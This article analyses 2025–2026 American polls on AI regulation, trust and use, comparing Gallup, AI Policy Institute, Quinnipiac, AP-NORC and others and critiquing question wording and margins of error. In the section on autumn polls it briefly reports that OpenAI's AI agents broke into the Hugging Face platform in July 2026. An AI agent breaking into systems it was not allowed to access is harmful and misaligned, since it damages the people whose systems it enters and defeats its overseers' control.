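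The 80% figure is poor evidence on this point, since Gallup did not distinguish the federal government from the states. Public Citizen's April memo includes better evidence from a November 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, in which 57% opposed using the defence bill to stop states from regulating AI and 19% supported it.

The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, asked a more detailed question in June 2026. It found that 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress passes federal legislation, and 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds the last two figures and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority.

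One could just as fairly add the first two, which gives 66% who would accept federal law taking over from state law, though most of them only if Congress had passed some rules first. The unpopular proposal is to remove state laws without replacing them.

### The choice on offer

The institute's June survey also helps explain why Gallup's figure was so high. In it, 1,007 likely voters chose between several pairs of policies for advanced AI, and support for each policy depended heavily on the alternative offered.

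| Choice in the AI Policy Institute survey | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

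The top row is almost the same as Gallup's result of 80%, 9% and 11%. In both cases the alternative was fewer rules for AI or none, which very few people want. When the alternative was milder oversight, such as voluntary review, support for the stricter option fell to between 62% and 65%.

A ban won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against mandatory standards. A campaigner who quoted the 63% as public support for prohibition would mislead people, because most of those voters would apparently rather have standards.

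The institute's survey is more specific than Gallup's about catastrophic risks. Its description of the mandatory standards included measures to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control, so respondents who chose the standards could not have been thinking only of risks such as stolen passwords. However, mentioning biological weapons probably makes the standards hard to reject.

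There are reasons to trust the institute's exact percentages less than Gallup's. Its respondents were volunteers from online panels, which makes its 4.2-point margin of error less dependable. It also has an interest in the subject, as the title of its report suggests. But a general bias towards caution would not explain why the same people's support for a ban moved by 42 points when the alternative changed.

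### More use of AI, but little more trust

In SCSP and Gallup's second survey, in June 2026, 68% of 3,152 adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025. The rise is about twice what chance could plausibly produce. More people were also using AI, but trust in it remained low and largely unchanged, and people had become less optimistic about its effects on the economy, productivity and jobs.

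Gallup's summary is mostly about skills and training. Two-thirds of adults supported programmes to teach workers how to use AI, and more than twice as many had asked an AI for help with the technology as had asked a person. The summary gives no new figure for the choice between safety rules and speed, so it does not show whether the 80% figure has changed. It names no authors, so it gives no evidence that Vigers was involved.

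The flat trust figure is a little surprising, because AI users were twice as likely as non-users to trust AI in 2025 (46% to 23%), and Gallup had suggested that wider use might build acceptance.

How much it should have risen depends on how many people took up AI. If a share $u$ of adults are users, the overall level of trust is

$$T = 0.46u + 0.23(1-u).$$

Overall trust was 31% in 2025, which implies that about 35% of adults were users. If another 10% of adults then started using AI and became as trusting as existing users, overall trust would rise by only 2.3 points. The margin of error for a change between two surveys of this size is probably about 4 points after weighting, so Gallup could easily have missed such a rise.

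Suppose instead that the newcomers kept their old opinions. Overall trust would stay at 31%, and trust among users would fall from 46% to about 41% because the newcomers were less trusting. Users would still be far more trusting than non-users, even though using AI had changed nobody's mind. Both surveys' results are therefore compatible with the view that trusting people took up AI first.

The 2026 result is evidence against a large effect of use on trust, but a small one is still possible. Experience may also have raised trust while something else, such as worry about jobs, lowered it. A survey of the same people in both years could separate these explanations by showing whether individuals became more trusting after they started using AI.

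Other surveys also found that Americans were using AI more but showed little sign of growing more comfortable with it. AP-NORC (2026), in a study with the data organisation USAFacts, found that daily use of AI chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI persisted. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, including many who used it daily. The share who said they were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%.

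### Gallup's survey with Bentley University

Another regular Gallup survey, run with Bentley University on business in society, found a clearer decline. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, while 52% thought it did equal amounts of both and 9% thought it did more good. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

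The change since 2025 looks smaller over a longer period. In 2023, 40% had said AI did more harm than good, so opinion improved for two years and then returned to its 2023 level. Trust in businesses was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Young adults are the exception. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This age group makes up about a fifth of adults, and the national figure barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so the share among adults aged 30 and over must have fallen by roughly five points.

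Young adults' trust in businesses also fell, from 30% to 20% in a year, and 41% now had no trust in them at all. Gallup notes that its other research found Generation Z adults becoming more negative about AI even as they adopted it. This fits poorly with the idea that using AI builds trust, although young people also have particular reasons to worry about AI and jobs. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade rose from 62% to 75%.

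### The autumn polls after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that this and other security breaches increased the pressure on Trump's hands-off approach to AI. Both SCSP-Gallup surveys came before the break-in, the first by more than a year, as did the AI Policy Institute's. CBS News, Quinnipiac University and AP-NORC published polls after it, in September and October.

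Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes the closest match to Gallup's trade-off question. It found that 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 and had a margin of error of 3.5 points.

Quinnipiac's question avoided two of the main problems with Gallup's wording, because it did not mention data security and it asked about a requirement rather than about maintaining unspecified rules. The proposal also goes further than the independent testing that 72% supported in Gallup's survey, because the standards would be compulsory. But questions that ask respondents only to support or oppose one proposal tend to attract agreement, and this one gave them no way to say they would have preferred a voluntary scheme.

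On September 29, after Quinnipiac's interviews had ended, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would accept voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. The AI Policy Institute's poll, in which respondents preferred required to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, is the more direct evidence of what voters would think of the agreement, though it covered government review, not assessment by outside firms.

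In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of respondents said American AI companies should slow down development, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

Quinnipiac's 30% is less than half the share who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose a slowdown instead, and many people who accept a pause when it is the only proposal offered would probably prefer something milder.

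Quinnipiac also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But even two months after the break-in, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

AP-NORC's survey has the strongest methods of the three. From September 24 to 28, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, some of them by telephone. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Labow reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

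In the same survey, about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). At least three in ten must therefore have rated human control highly and competition with China lower. The comparison is rough, because respondents rated each aim separately and those who rated both highly did not have to choose between them.

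Quinnipiac's figures have the same limitation. Claims Journal reports that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but adds that it is unclear how people rank safety against staying ahead. At least half of adults must have held both views.

The evidence that the break-in caused these large majorities is weak. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, five months before the break-in and almost identical to AP-NORC's 64%. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Quinnipiac's own trend is better evidence. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

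Opinion of AI even improved for a while. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The break-in may have made existing worries more urgent or more specific without creating many new ones.

The polls differ on which age group worries most. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or over, in line with the Bentley-Gallup results. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. The institute surveyed likely voters from volunteer panels, and young people who vote and join such panels may be unusually keen on technology. Its question also let people weigh concern against excitement, and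 a young person can easily feel both strongly.

By the autumn, support for regulation was high enough to matter in the midterm elections. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Gallup's wording, "maintain", could not measure this demand for change. Rutgers found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

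In AP-NORC's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.
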